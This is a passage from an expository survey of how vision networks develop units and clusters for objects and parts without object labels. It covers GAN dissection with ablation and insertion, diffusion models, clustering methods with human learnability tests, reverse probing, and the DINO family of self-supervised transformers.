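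The rotation experiment doesn't rule out that the self-supervised networks had learned objects but spread them over many units. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the networks trained with labels also did much better when Zhou and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations. The comparison covers small networks and the self-supervised tasks available by 2017, so it doesn't extend to the DINO models.

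Labels also influence which objects get a unit, even when the labels don't name objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a network trained on 2.4 million photographs with 205 scene labels, such as "bedroom", and no object labels. Workers looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most and named what the highlighted regions had in common. In the last layer, 15 of the 256 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different type, while 115 detected no object. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful it was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object labels, many of which name animals, had 15 units for dogs.

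### Tree units in a network that draws churches

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined generative adversarial networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, layer by layer, into a picture 256 pixels across. Training adjusts the generator so that a second network, the discriminator, classifies more of its pictures as real photographs. Each generator was trained on unlabelled photographs of one kind of scene, such as church exteriors.

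In a classifier, a tree unit responds to a tree already in the photograph, but a generator's unit is active before the picture exists, so a match means that its activation map lines up with the place where a tree later appears. Nobody had outlined the objects in the generated pictures, so the researchers labelled the pixels with a segmentation network, which had itself been trained on labelled scenes. They also replaced the fixed activation threshold with one chosen for each unit and label, so that the area where activation exceeded it gave the most information about the labelled area.

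In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Of the 512 units in its layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. The first layer had almost no units for objects, which appeared mainly in the fourth to seventh layers. From the tenth layer on, units matched materials, edges and colours. This order is roughly the reverse of that in a classifier.

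Units for parts were also common. A generator of conference rooms had separate units for a person's head and body. In a later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a kitchen generator and counted 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts in the layer with the most matches. The label set favours parts, with 1,452 part labels to 335 for objects, and some of the part labels just mean the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. But the same labels gave the opposite balance in a scene classifier, whose last convolutional layer had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. A generator may need more units for parts because it has to draw each piece of an object, such as an oven, in the right place.

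A fixed list of labels misses some units. For the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues asked five to nine people to describe each of 512 units. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed, and the automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these. One of the 47 it missed was a unit for the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, because the segmentation network has no label for them.

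People can also mislabel units. They called one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it mostly matched ceilings. The segmentation network makes errors too, and its average IoU against human outlines is only 23.4 percent for objects and 28.8 percent for parts.

### Switching trees off

An activation map that lines up with trees doesn't prove that the unit draws them. It might control the grass that usually lies below a tree, or pass on a signal that the next layer ignores. To find out, Bau and colleagues kept the random input the same, changed only the chosen units and generated the picture again. Any difference between the two pictures must come from the change. In an ablation they set the units to zero, and in an insertion they set them to the average value the units have where the object is present. Their measure of a set of units is

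*δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]*

Here *s* is the share of the picture that the segmentation network labels as the object, *x_on* is the picture with the units forced on, *x_off* is the picture with them set to zero, and *E* is the average over many pictures and places. For rare objects, the effect is the difference between the on and off averages, divided by the object's usual share. If doors normally covered 1 percent of a picture, 3 percent with the units on and 0.2 percent with them off, the effect would be 2.8 times the usual area.

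With 512 units, there are too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the intervention changes it. They adjusted the weights to make *δ* large while keeping them small overall, then selected the 20 units with the largest weights.

The clearest figure comes from the 2020 study, which chose units by IoU alone. In a generator of church pictures, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and where a tree had stood in front of one, the new picture showed walls and windows that had not been visible. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. Later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever usually surrounds it.

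Setting 20 units to zero puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, so changes in its pictures could come from general damage. To control for this, Bau and colleagues (2018) measured the distance between generated and real pictures on a standard scale, where lower is better. Ablating 20 random units left the distance almost unchanged, at 43.17 against 43.16 before. Ablating 20 units that a person had chosen because they were most active in pictures with visible flaws improved it to 27.14. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on which units it removes.

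In conference rooms, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to the scene, such as chairs in a conference room. They don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that 20 units were too few. Since 65 units match sofas in a living room, chairs in a conference room may also depend on far more than 20, and the remaining units would still generate them.

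Other results show that several units do contribute to the same concept. In the kitchen generator of the 2020 study, the activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But large windows also appeared when the unit was inactive, so Bau and colleagues infer that other units can produce them. In a scene classifier, they found that removing more units lowered accuracy further. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Without the four most important units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy fell to 64.0 percent, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. These results weaken Freiesleben's inference that a network could lose all 37 of its airplane units with only minor harm.

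### Doors that appear only on buildings

Ablation tests whether trees depend on certain units, while insertion tests whether activating units is enough to produce an object. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in the church generator and forced them on at one place in the activation map. Where that place was on a building, this usually produced a door or enlarged an existing one. Although the forced values were the same every time, the doors varied in size, angle, material and style to suit the building.

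In most places no door appeared. The insertion worked best on buildings, especially where there was already a window. Forcing the units on in the sky or on a tree produced nothing that looked like a door. In 2020 Bau and colleagues repeated the insertion at every place in the map for 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern.

The researchers traced the signal through the later layers. The change grew up to the twelfth layer, and its effect on the final layers was larger near a building than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings, and can cancel it. The 2018 study did not establish how they do this.

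The door units seem to signal that a door should appear, and other parts of the network then either produce a suitable door or suppress it. If the units simply stored the pixels of a door, forcing them on would paint one anywhere. For a generator trained on photographs of people taking pictures, the equivalent test would be whether forcing on "camera" units put a camera in someone's hands but not in the clouds. The church generator has learned only from churches, and these tests don't show that its door units would work for a kitchen cupboard or a car.

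### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since become a common type of image generator. Many of them train with captions, but Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, studied one that trained on small ImageNet photographs without labels or text. They looked at the 512 channels in the middle of the network and averaged each channel's activation over the whole picture. To measure how selective a channel is, they used the ratio

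*(Σ c)² / (n Σ c²)*

where *c* is the channel's average activation for one of *n* photographs. A channel that is equally active for 500 of 50,000 photographs, and silent for the rest, scores 0.01. One that is equally active for all of them scores 1.

The channels fell into two groups, one active for most photographs and the other for only a few. Four of the selective channels were most active for photographs of dog faces, a bird on a branch, cylindrical objects that filled the frame, and regular grids. So a diffusion model can develop units for recognisable things without labels, although the pictures that activate a channel most are again weak evidence of how it responds to other pictures. Grouping photographs by all 512 channel averages produced clusters that only partly matched ImageNet's object categories.

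Kadkhodaie and colleagues also generated new pictures, steering them until their 512 averages matched those of a chosen photograph. The results resembled the photograph in layout and detail. This intervention shows that the averages together capture much of what is in a picture. But it acts on all the channels at once, so it doesn't identify a set of dog units the way the church experiments identified tree units.

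Researchers have run closer equivalents of the GAN experiments on models that generate pictures from text, usually by changing features found by a sparse autoencoder. In *SAeUron* (2025), Cywiński and Deja selected features for removing objects such as rabbits and trees, and some of the rabbit features were active mainly on the animals' faces and ears. In *ESSI* (2026), Baker tests whether the same features can both remove and insert 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo. These results support the general finding that internal features can control objects, but the models learned from captions rather than from images alone. The prompt also makes ablations harder to interpret. Baker notes that the prompt and the later layers can restore a removed object, so a rabbit that survives doesn't prove that the features were the wrong ones.

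## Clusters that match no label, and how people judge them

Network dissection can only find concepts that are on its list of labels, which is why it missed the unit for letterbox bars. Researchers can instead use a model's representations to sort whole photographs into groups, then test whether people can make sense of the groups. Some methods produce these groups during training, and for other models researchers can cluster the representations afterwards.

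### Training on groups that the network makes itself

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, trained AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without their labels. Before each pass through the data, their method, DeepCluster, uses K-means to divide the photographs into *k* groups so that each photograph's representation is close to its group's average. The network then learns to predict the group numbers, which serve as labels, from randomly cropped and flipped versions of the photographs. The next pass begins with new groups based on the updated network's representations.

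DeepCluster's first groups come from a network with random weights, but even these carry some information. A classifier trained with labels on top of a random AlexNet gets 12 percent of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. DeepCluster builds on this weak signal, and its groups shared more and more information with the ImageNet labels as training went on.

The procedure can fail in an obvious way. If every photograph is in the same group, the network can predict the group perfectly while ignoring its input. Caron and colleagues prevented this by splitting another group whenever one became empty, and by drawing training images equally from all groups. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, built the balance into the objective instead. Their method, SeLa, chooses both the network's weights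 and a label *yᵢ* for each of *N* images *xᵢ* so as to minimise

*−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)*

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives to the label, and each of the *K* labels must go to the same number of images. With 3,000 labels, a network that ignored its input would do best by giving each label a probability of 1/3,000. Its loss would be ln 3,000 ≈ 8.0, while a network that distinguished the groups perfectly would have a loss of 0.

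The regrouping is essential. When Asano and colleagues kept the initial random groups, a linear probe on AlexNet's fourth layer classified 18.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 44.7 percent with 80 rounds of regrouping.

ImageNet may make the task easier, because people assembled it from categories of similar size. To check this, Caron and colleagues trained DeepCluster on a million random photographs from Flickr as well. They fine-tuned both networks with labels on a separate classification task, where the ImageNet network scored 73.7 and the Flickr network scored 69.3. The best earlier unsupervised method had scored 67.7 after training on ImageNet.

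### What the ImageNet labels miss

One way to judge the groups is to compare them with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. By the end of SeLa's training, the purest groups contained images from almost only one class. The average group does poorly by this standard, because it was as mixed as if it contained equal numbers of images from 66 classes.

There are many reasonable ways to sort photographs. Asano and colleagues mention colour, size and viewpoint as well as type of object. Caron and colleagues found units in DeepCluster that seemed to respond to blurred backgrounds, which depend on how someone used the camera rather than on the subject, and which have no label in ImageNet.

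Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, set out to measure whether groups are coherent without relying on such labels. They used ImageNet only to choose a varied sample of groups, which they ranked by purity:

*purity = 1 − H / ln 1,000*

A group's purity depends on *H*, the entropy of its ImageNet labels, which measures how mixed they are. A group from a single class has a purity of 1, an equal mixture of 10 classes has 0.67, and an equal mixture of 100 has 0.33. One of SeLa's groups consisted of images of babies. Its purity was only intermediate, because ImageNet has no class for babies and the most common label in the group was "bassinet". Other groups appeared to consist of things made of felt, or black circles.

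### Learning a group from ten examples

Laina and colleagues call a group learnable if people who have seen a few of its members can recognise new ones. In each task, participants saw ten photographs from a group. They then saw two more, one from the group and one from outside it, and chose the one that fitted better. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In one version, the outside photograph came from anywhere else in the collection, and in a harder version it came from the most similar group.

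The researchers tested 70 groups from SeLa and 70 from MoCo, a view-matching method that also trains the network to give different photographs different representations. MoCo doesn't group images itself, so they applied K-means to its representations. Each method had 3,000 groups, and the researchers took ten from each of seven purity ranges. They added 20 ImageNet classes for comparison. Including the tests with descriptions, 25,829 people took part in 12,000 tasks, and three people answered each task.

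The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with SeLa first and MoCo second.

| Purity | Examples, random alternative | Examples, similar alternative | Written description | Automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 / 89.8 | 55.3 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 83.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 60.0 / 63.2 | 95.3 / 95.0 | 93.3 / 90.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 / 96.5 | 71.8 / 62.5 | 94.3 / 96.5 | 94.5 / 92.7 |
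| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 63.2 / 64.7 | 97.0 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 65.3 / 63.5 | 95.8 / 98.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 63.8 / 64.3 | 99.0 / 97.8 | 98.2 / 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 / 99.2 | 72.2 / 74.8 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | – | 95.6 | – |

When the alternative was random, people learned groups of middling purity almost as well as ImageNet classes. A group can therefore mix many ImageNet labels and still be coherent to people. Scores fell clearly only in the lowest purity range, where many groups consisted of blurry or grainy pictures. Because the researchers sampled evenly across purity ranges, the results don't show what share of all 3,000 groups people could learn.

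When the alternative was a similar group, the scores dropped to between 55 and 75 percent. Laina and colleagues attribute this to having three times as many groups as ImageNet has classes, so neighbouring groups often show nearly the same thing. Sometimes the difference is easy to see. For example, SeLa had separate groups for portraits and full-body views of snow leopards, and for beach and indoor volleyball. Both methods tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings or pose rather than breed.

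The gap between the two versions suggests that people often learned a broader category than the model's group. Suppose a group contains only cameras seen from the front. A participant who notices only that they are all cameras will still choose correctly whenever the other picture shows something else, which is nearly always.

### Replacing the examples with words

Laina and colleagues measured describability by repeating the task with a short text in place of the ten examples. Descriptions written by people worked about as well as examples for most groups. They worked better for SeLa's least pure groups, where people answered correctly 84.2 percent of the time with descriptions and 71.8 percent with examples. A phrase such as "low quality photo" can help people notice a shared property that is easy to overlook in ten pictures of different things. For the ImageNet classes, people were correct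 95.6 percent of the time when the class names served as descriptions. Some of the names may have misled them, since the 20 classes included two butterflies called "admiral" and "monarch".

The researchers also generated descriptions automatically. They ran a captioning model on every photograph, then chose for each group the caption closest in meaning to the others in that group and furthest from those in other groups. In most purity ranges, these captions came within about three points of the written descriptions. The captions failed on some groups united by a material or shape, giving "tennis ball" for the felt group and "cup of coffee" for the black circles. In addition, 27 SeLa groups got the same caption, "biological species perched on a branch".

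In a further test, the researchers entered each SeLa caption into an image search and gave the first ten results to the model. In 91 percent of comparisons, the model rated a result for a group's caption as more likely to belong to that group than a result for another group's caption. But it placed only 7.9 percent of the results in the exact group the caption described. For the groups used in the human tests, the figure was 12.6 percent with automatic captions and 18.4 percent with written descriptions. Most of these texts therefore distinguish a group from a random alternative but do not specify where the model draws the group's boundaries.

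### Newer tests with people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have run related tests on newer models, and some address the problem that participants can answer correctly for the wrong reason. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises an earlier test in which participants see photographs that activate a unit strongly and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new photographs activates it. In one example, the weakly activating photographs make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out one of the choices without knowing what the unit does detect. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating photographs with images that reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, participants would then be right half the time.

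*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people chose matching images, looked for an intruder among five images, and named concepts or wrote "no pattern". In one sample question, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a correct answer isn't evidence of which difference the participant noticed.

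In a stricter test, people predict a feature's activation. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people started with five example images for each of two dictionary features, found by a sparse autoencoder in DINO's representations of bird photographs. They named each feature, then rated how strongly it would respond in each of 16 parts of ten images, so they needed to know where it responds as well as its general subject. But the test took 25 minutes on average and covered only two features, one for leafless branches and one for water. The researchers had picked both from among the most active, so the results give little idea of how well people would do on a typical feature.

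Other studies still rely on opinions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared automatic scores with participants' ratings of how clear a unit's example images were. Such ratings show whether the examples seem to belong together, but not whether anyone could predict the unit's response to a new image.

### Predicting the group from its attributes

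Tests with thousands of participants are hard to repeat for every new model. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) developed an automatic alternative in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. A linear probe predicts a label from a representation, and they did the reverse. They quantised the representations by replacing each one with the number of its K-means cluster, then predicted the cluster from a list of the photograph's attributes.

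The list has about 2,300 entries. They include the ImageNet classes, other objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For everything except the ImageNet classes, the researchers relied mainly on classifiers trained with labels on other datasets. They measured how much the attributes *y* reveal about the cluster *c* by the mutual information:

*I(c; y) = H(c) − H(c | y)*

*H(c)* is the uncertainty about the cluster before the attributes are known, and *H(c | y)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *H(c | y)* is hard to compute exactly, so the researchers trained a linear model to predict the cluster from the attributes and used its average error on held-out photographs as an estimate. An imperfect predictor makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the method tends to underestimate how much information the attributes give about the cluster.

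In an invented example, a model sorts 400 photographs into four clusters of 100: cameras with a person, cameras alone, French horns with a person and French horns alone. Identifying one of four equal clusters takes 2 bits. The label "camera" or "French horn" leaves two equally likely clusters, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the labels provide 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. Adding a person detector that is right for 90 photographs in each cluster reduces the remaining uncertainty to 0.47 bits and raises the information to 1.53 bits. The researchers found a real case in a later version of MoCo, which had two clusters of French horns that became easier to tell apart once the attributes included "person".

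Reverse probing can also detect combinations that a linear probe misses. For example, a model might form four clusters at the corners of a square, with red squares and red circles at opposite corners and the blue shapes at the other two. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe would not find a single direction for colour. Reverse probing would still detect the pattern, because colour and shape together are enough to predict the cluster.

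### How the training methods ranked

Laina and colleagues compared a wide range of methods, using 1,000 clusters for each. The table shows some results for one architecture, ResNet-50, with mutual information rescaled so that 100 is the maximum. The number of training passes through the data differed between methods.

| Method | Clustering during training | Linear probe, percent correct | Reverse probe |
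|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | no | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| SwAV | yes | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| MoCo-v3 | no | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| BYOL | no | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | yes | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| OBoW | yes | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| SeLa-v2 | yes | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| MoCo-v2 | no | 67.7 | 64.8 |
| PCL-v2 | yes | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| Training with labels | – | – | 83.2 |

The two measures correlate strongly across all the methods, but the top methods rank differently on each. DINO and SwAV have the highest linear-probe accuracy in the table, while MoCo-v3 and OBoW lead on the reverse probe. Methods that use clustering tend to do better on the reverse probe than others with similar linear accuracy, as PCL-v2 does compared with MoCo-v2. Longer training can also move the measures in opposite directions. Training DeepCluster-v2 for 800 passes instead of 400 raised its linear accuracy from 74.3 to 75.2 percent but lowered its reverse-probe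 score from 70.9 to 69.4.

The reverse probe relies on clusters, so it might favour methods that train with them. The researchers reply that MoCo-v3 does not use clustering and still ranks at or near the top, and that the methods' order stays mostly the same with 1,000 to 3,000 clusters. However, with more clusters, BYOL catches up with the leaders and PCL-v2 falls behind, so PCL-v2's lead over methods with similar linear accuracy may partly depend on the number of clusters.

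The reverse probe's score also depends heavily on ImageNet's classes. With those labels alone, MoCo-v3 scored 67.7 and the original MoCo scored 47.7. Adding scene attributes raised the original MoCo's score by 2.9 points but MoCo-v3's by only 0.3. A high score therefore largely reflects clusters that resemble ImageNet classes, even though the model never saw the labels.

The researchers also tested the probes, without retraining them, on ObjectNet, a more difficult set of photographs. For DeepCluster-v2, the share of photographs whose cluster the probe predicted correctly fell from 47.2 to 19.7 percent. The clusters may contain different things when the photographs change, or the attribute classifiers may make more mistakes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

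### Regularities that people do not recognise

Learnability, describability and reverse probing all compare a model's groups with human categories. A low score could mean that a group is arbitrary, or that it follows a pattern in the images that people don't notice and the attribute list omits.

Some groups are probably arbitrary. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the representations form one continuous cloud. In DeepCluster, a significant fraction of the photographs kept changing groups from one pass to the next, even late in training.

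Other results suggest that the groups contain useful information beyond the categories people would choose. DeepCluster worked best with 10,000 groups, ten times the number of ImageNet classes. Asano and colleagues used the labels SeLa had assigned to train a new AlexNet from scratch. A linear probe was 46.5 percent accurate on the new network and 46.7 percent on the original. Labels from a ResNet-50 produced a better AlexNet than AlexNet's own labels did. If the groups had been arbitrary, the new networks should have done about as badly as the one trained on random groups. But these experiments used all the groups together, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the groups that people cannot learn.

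The clusters from SeLa and MoCo also matched each other more closely than either set matched ImageNet's labels. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect agreement), Laina and colleagues measured 44.0 between the two methods, 40.7 between SeLa and ImageNet, and 37.3 between MoCo and ImageNet. This suggests that the photographs contain regularities that ImageNet's labels don't capture, although the two methods also used the same training images and altered them in similar ways.

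How people judge a group doesn't show whether the model uses it. SeLa and DeepCluster are trained to predict an image's group, so they must use whatever features distinguish the groups. For MoCo, the researchers created the groups after training, using K-means. MoCo may use the differences behind these groups, but K-means set the boundaries. Neither study by Laina and colleagues used ablation to test whether the models use the groups.

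These tests could miss some regularities, and position is a simple example. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports how 16 people rated units and dictionary features, and it also sorts dictionary features into categories. One category is for features that respond at a fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows. Ten photographs that activate such a feature might have no visible content in common, so participants in a learnability test would have nothing to learn from them, even though the feature carries exact information about location. Another category, "uninterpretable", is for features in which the researchers could find no common pattern, but the model might still use them.

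## Objects and parts in the DINO models

A model that can sort whole photographs into groups may not be able to separate the objects within a photograph. In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, reported that a vision transformer trained without labels did separate them, although its training task didn't require it. They called their method DINO. Meta released DINOv2 in 2023 and DINOv3 in 2025, and much of the recent work on visual concepts examines these models.

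### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, typically 16 pixels across in DINO, and multiplies the pixels of each square by learned weights to produce a patch token. It also has a class token, which belongs to no square and collects information from the whole image. The name is left over from labelled training. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in DINO's transformers.

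The tokens exchange information within each layer through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of which are lists of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The average is used to update the token. A patch token from a camera's lens can therefore take in information from the strap or the photographer's hand. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in "heads" that have their own learned parameters.

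### Self-distillation step by step

Distillation usually means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large, already trained one. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a form of distillation that doesn't need an already trained network. DINO uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, and builds the teacher from the student during training.

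From each photograph, the algorithm takes two large crops and several small ones, and randomly alters their colours and sharpness. The student processes every crop, but the teacher processes only the large ones. For each crop, a few extra layers on top of the class token produce *K* scores, which a softmax function converts into shares that add up to 1. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

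*−Σ P_t(x) log P_s(x′)*

where *P_t* is the teacher's list of shares for a large crop *x*, and *P_s* is the student's list for a different crop *x′* of the same photograph. The sum runs over the *K* shares and over all such pairs of crops. After each step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's. Early in training, the new teacher is 99.6 percent old teacher and 0.4 percent student. This makes the teacher a running average of past students, and Caron and colleagues found that it classified photographs better than the current student throughout training. When they used an exact copy of the student instead, the method failed completely.

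As with DeepCluster, the networks could succeed by giving the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts each score's recent average, and sharpening divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. Suppose that *K* is 3 and the teacher's scores for a crop are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With a temperature of 0.1, the shares are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. With a temperature of 0.04, they are 91.8, 7.5 and 0.6 percent, so the first output gets a much larger share. But if the first score averages 0.5 over all pictures and the others average 0.3, only the second score is above its average for this crop. Centring turns the scores into 0, 0.1 and 0, and at a temperature of 0.04 the second output gets 86 percent. Without centring, a single output dominated for every picture, and without sharpening, all *K* shares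 became equal.

Matching crops pushes the model to represent what the crops have in common. If one small crop shows only a camera's lens, the student must match the output that the teacher produces from most of the photograph. Representing that a camera is present helps the student do this, for the same reason that the hidden variable "camera" helped to predict a shutter button. The lens's pixels and position don't help, because they differ in the teacher's crop, but anything else the crops share does, such as the setting or the lighting. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that DINO grouped pictures by colour and style more than CLIP did.

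### Attention that outlines objects

Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet photographs without labels, then plotted which patches the class token attended to in the last layer. In their examples, the bright areas follow the outlines of objects, and different attention heads highlight different objects or parts, including a small flag.

They measured this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For each attention map, they kept the patches that held 60 percent of the attention and compared their area with the human outline, using the same intersection over union as network dissection. A small DINO transformer scored 45.9 out of 100. The same architecture scored 27.3 after training with labels and 22.0 with random weights. A score of 45.9 means a loose match, and the researchers chose each model's best head for their illustrations. The comparison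 with labelled training is still informative, because both networks learned from ImageNet and neither received any outlines.

Another test needs no trained classifier. The researchers stored DINO's representations of the labelled training photographs, found the 20 nearest to each new photograph, and predicted its class by a vote among their labels. With a small transformer using 8-pixel patches, this gave the right ImageNet class 78.3 percent of the time, a high score for 2021. With 16-pixel patches, the vote was right 74.5 percent of the time and a linear probe 77.0 percent. The gap was wider for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size also trained with DINO, where the vote scored 67.5 percent and the probe 75.3. Photographs of one class therefore lay unusually close together in the transformer's representation.

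### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 changed

DINO's training task involves only the class token, so patch tokens learn indirectly. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a task for the patch tokens, taken from a method called iBOT. The algorithm hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must reproduce the teacher's output for each hidden patch. Another term in the objective spreads the representations of different photographs apart. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 85 million for the largest transformer in the 2021 study, and was trained on 142 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million.

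DINOv3 is larger still, with 6.7 billion parameters. Its training set has 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that when they scaled up the DINOv2 method, the patch tokens of large models got worse as training went on. Similarity maps between patches were clean early in training but later became noisy.

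Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of the similarity between every pair of patches in an image. An image with 196 patches gives a table of 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. Training penalises the student when its table differs from that of an earlier version of the teacher, saved before the decline. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that this preserves the relations between patches without fixing the features themselves. For example, the numbers that represent the patches of a lens can change as long as the patches stay as similar to each other as they were.

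### Matching parts in matching colours

Researchers often show what patch tokens contain by colouring them using principal components analysis (PCA). Oquab and colleagues pooled the patch tokens from a few related photographs and found the three directions along which the tokens varied most. Each patch's values along these directions set the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. The first direction largely separated objects from background, so they used a threshold on it to remove the background.

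In the example pictures, the same part gets the same colour even when the pose, style or kind of object changes. If this held for photographs of a folding camera and a compact camera, both lenses might be green and both bodies red. No one told the model which patches correspond, and the colours are calculated without labels.

These pictures are suggestive, but Oquab and colleagues selected the photographs and grouped related ones, and the PCA directions depend on those choices. The pictures also show only three directions, while each token has 1,536 numbers. Two patches could share a colour because both are at the top of an object, not because they show the same part. The colours also don't show whether a lens patch describes the lens or the whole camera. PCA can return at most as many directions as a token has numbers, whereas a dictionary that researchers later learned from DINOv2 has 32,000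 entries.

### Human choices in unlabelled data

None of this training used labels, but critics can fairly object that people shaped it in other ways. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, and ImageNet's makers collected photographs by category. DINO's crop rule suits such pictures. In Caron and colleagues' example, a large crop covers more than half of the photograph's area, so it must span more than half of the width and more than half of the height, and therefore always includes the centre. If there is a camera at the centre, every target the teacher produces comes from a crop showing at least part of the camera. In a cluttered street scene, the crops might share only the street.

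People's categories also influenced which images DINOv2 trained on. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in existing datasets, including ImageNet, a collection of landmarks and several sets of closely related categories. For each image in the larger of these datasets, they typically retrieved the four most similar web images. They used no labels or text, and the network that measured similarity had also trained without labels. But people had built the existing datasets around categories, so a category with many images in them would bring in many more from the web. Siméoni and colleagues also selected DINOv3's images automatically, from about 17 billion according to the polyp study, and mixed in some of ImageNet itself.

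There is good evidence that the choice of training images matters. When Caron and colleagues trained DINO on 1.2 million landmark photographs instead of ImageNet, its score for retrieving pictures of the same Oxford landmark rose from 41.8 to 51.5. Oquab and colleagues say that uncurated data usually lead to much worse features, which is why they built their selection system.

The strongest reply is that selecting a photograph doesn't mark anything inside it. Adding camera pictures to a collection makes cameras more common but doesn't show the model where the lens is. Centred subjects alone can't explain DINO's outlines either, because the network trained with labels saw the same kind of photographs and scored only 27.3. Less selective data can also work. DeepCluster lost only a few points when it trained on random Flickr photographs, and Siméoni and colleagues cite *Scaling Language-Free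 Visual Representation Learning* as an example of successful scaling without curation. However, the images in that paper came from a collection used to train CLIP, so people had at least thought them worth captioning. Hidden selection therefore weakens claims about whole-image categories more than claims about parts.

### Objects from motion

Video provides a cue that depends less on framing, because the pixels of a single object tend to move together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this cue in *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* to train a network that takes single images. They used an existing program to estimate how far each pixel moves between frames, then grouped neighbouring pixels with similar motion and treated the largest group as background. During training, they sampled 200 pixels from a frame, pulled the representations of pixels in the same foreground group together, and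 pushed those from different groups to at least a set distance apart.

This trains the network to separate individual objects rather than categories. DINO-type training does little to make the network distinguish two identical cameras on a table, but the motion method does so if one of them moves. A moving viewpoint can also separate them, because near objects shift across the image faster than distant ones.

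Li and colleagues obtained 195 million usable frames from 7,163 hours of video. They then used the trained network to propose more objects and kept those whose edges matched edges in the motion, which raised the total to 421 million frames. They fine-tuned the resulting network and DINOv3 with labels and compared them on driving tasks.

| Network size | Depth error, motion / DINOv3 (lower is better) | 3D detection, motion / DINOv3 (higher is better) |
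|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.044 / 0.052 | 50.8 / 47.2 |
| Base | 0.043 / 0.047 | 51.9 / 52.4 |
| Large | 0.042 / 0.044 | 52.9 / 56.4 |

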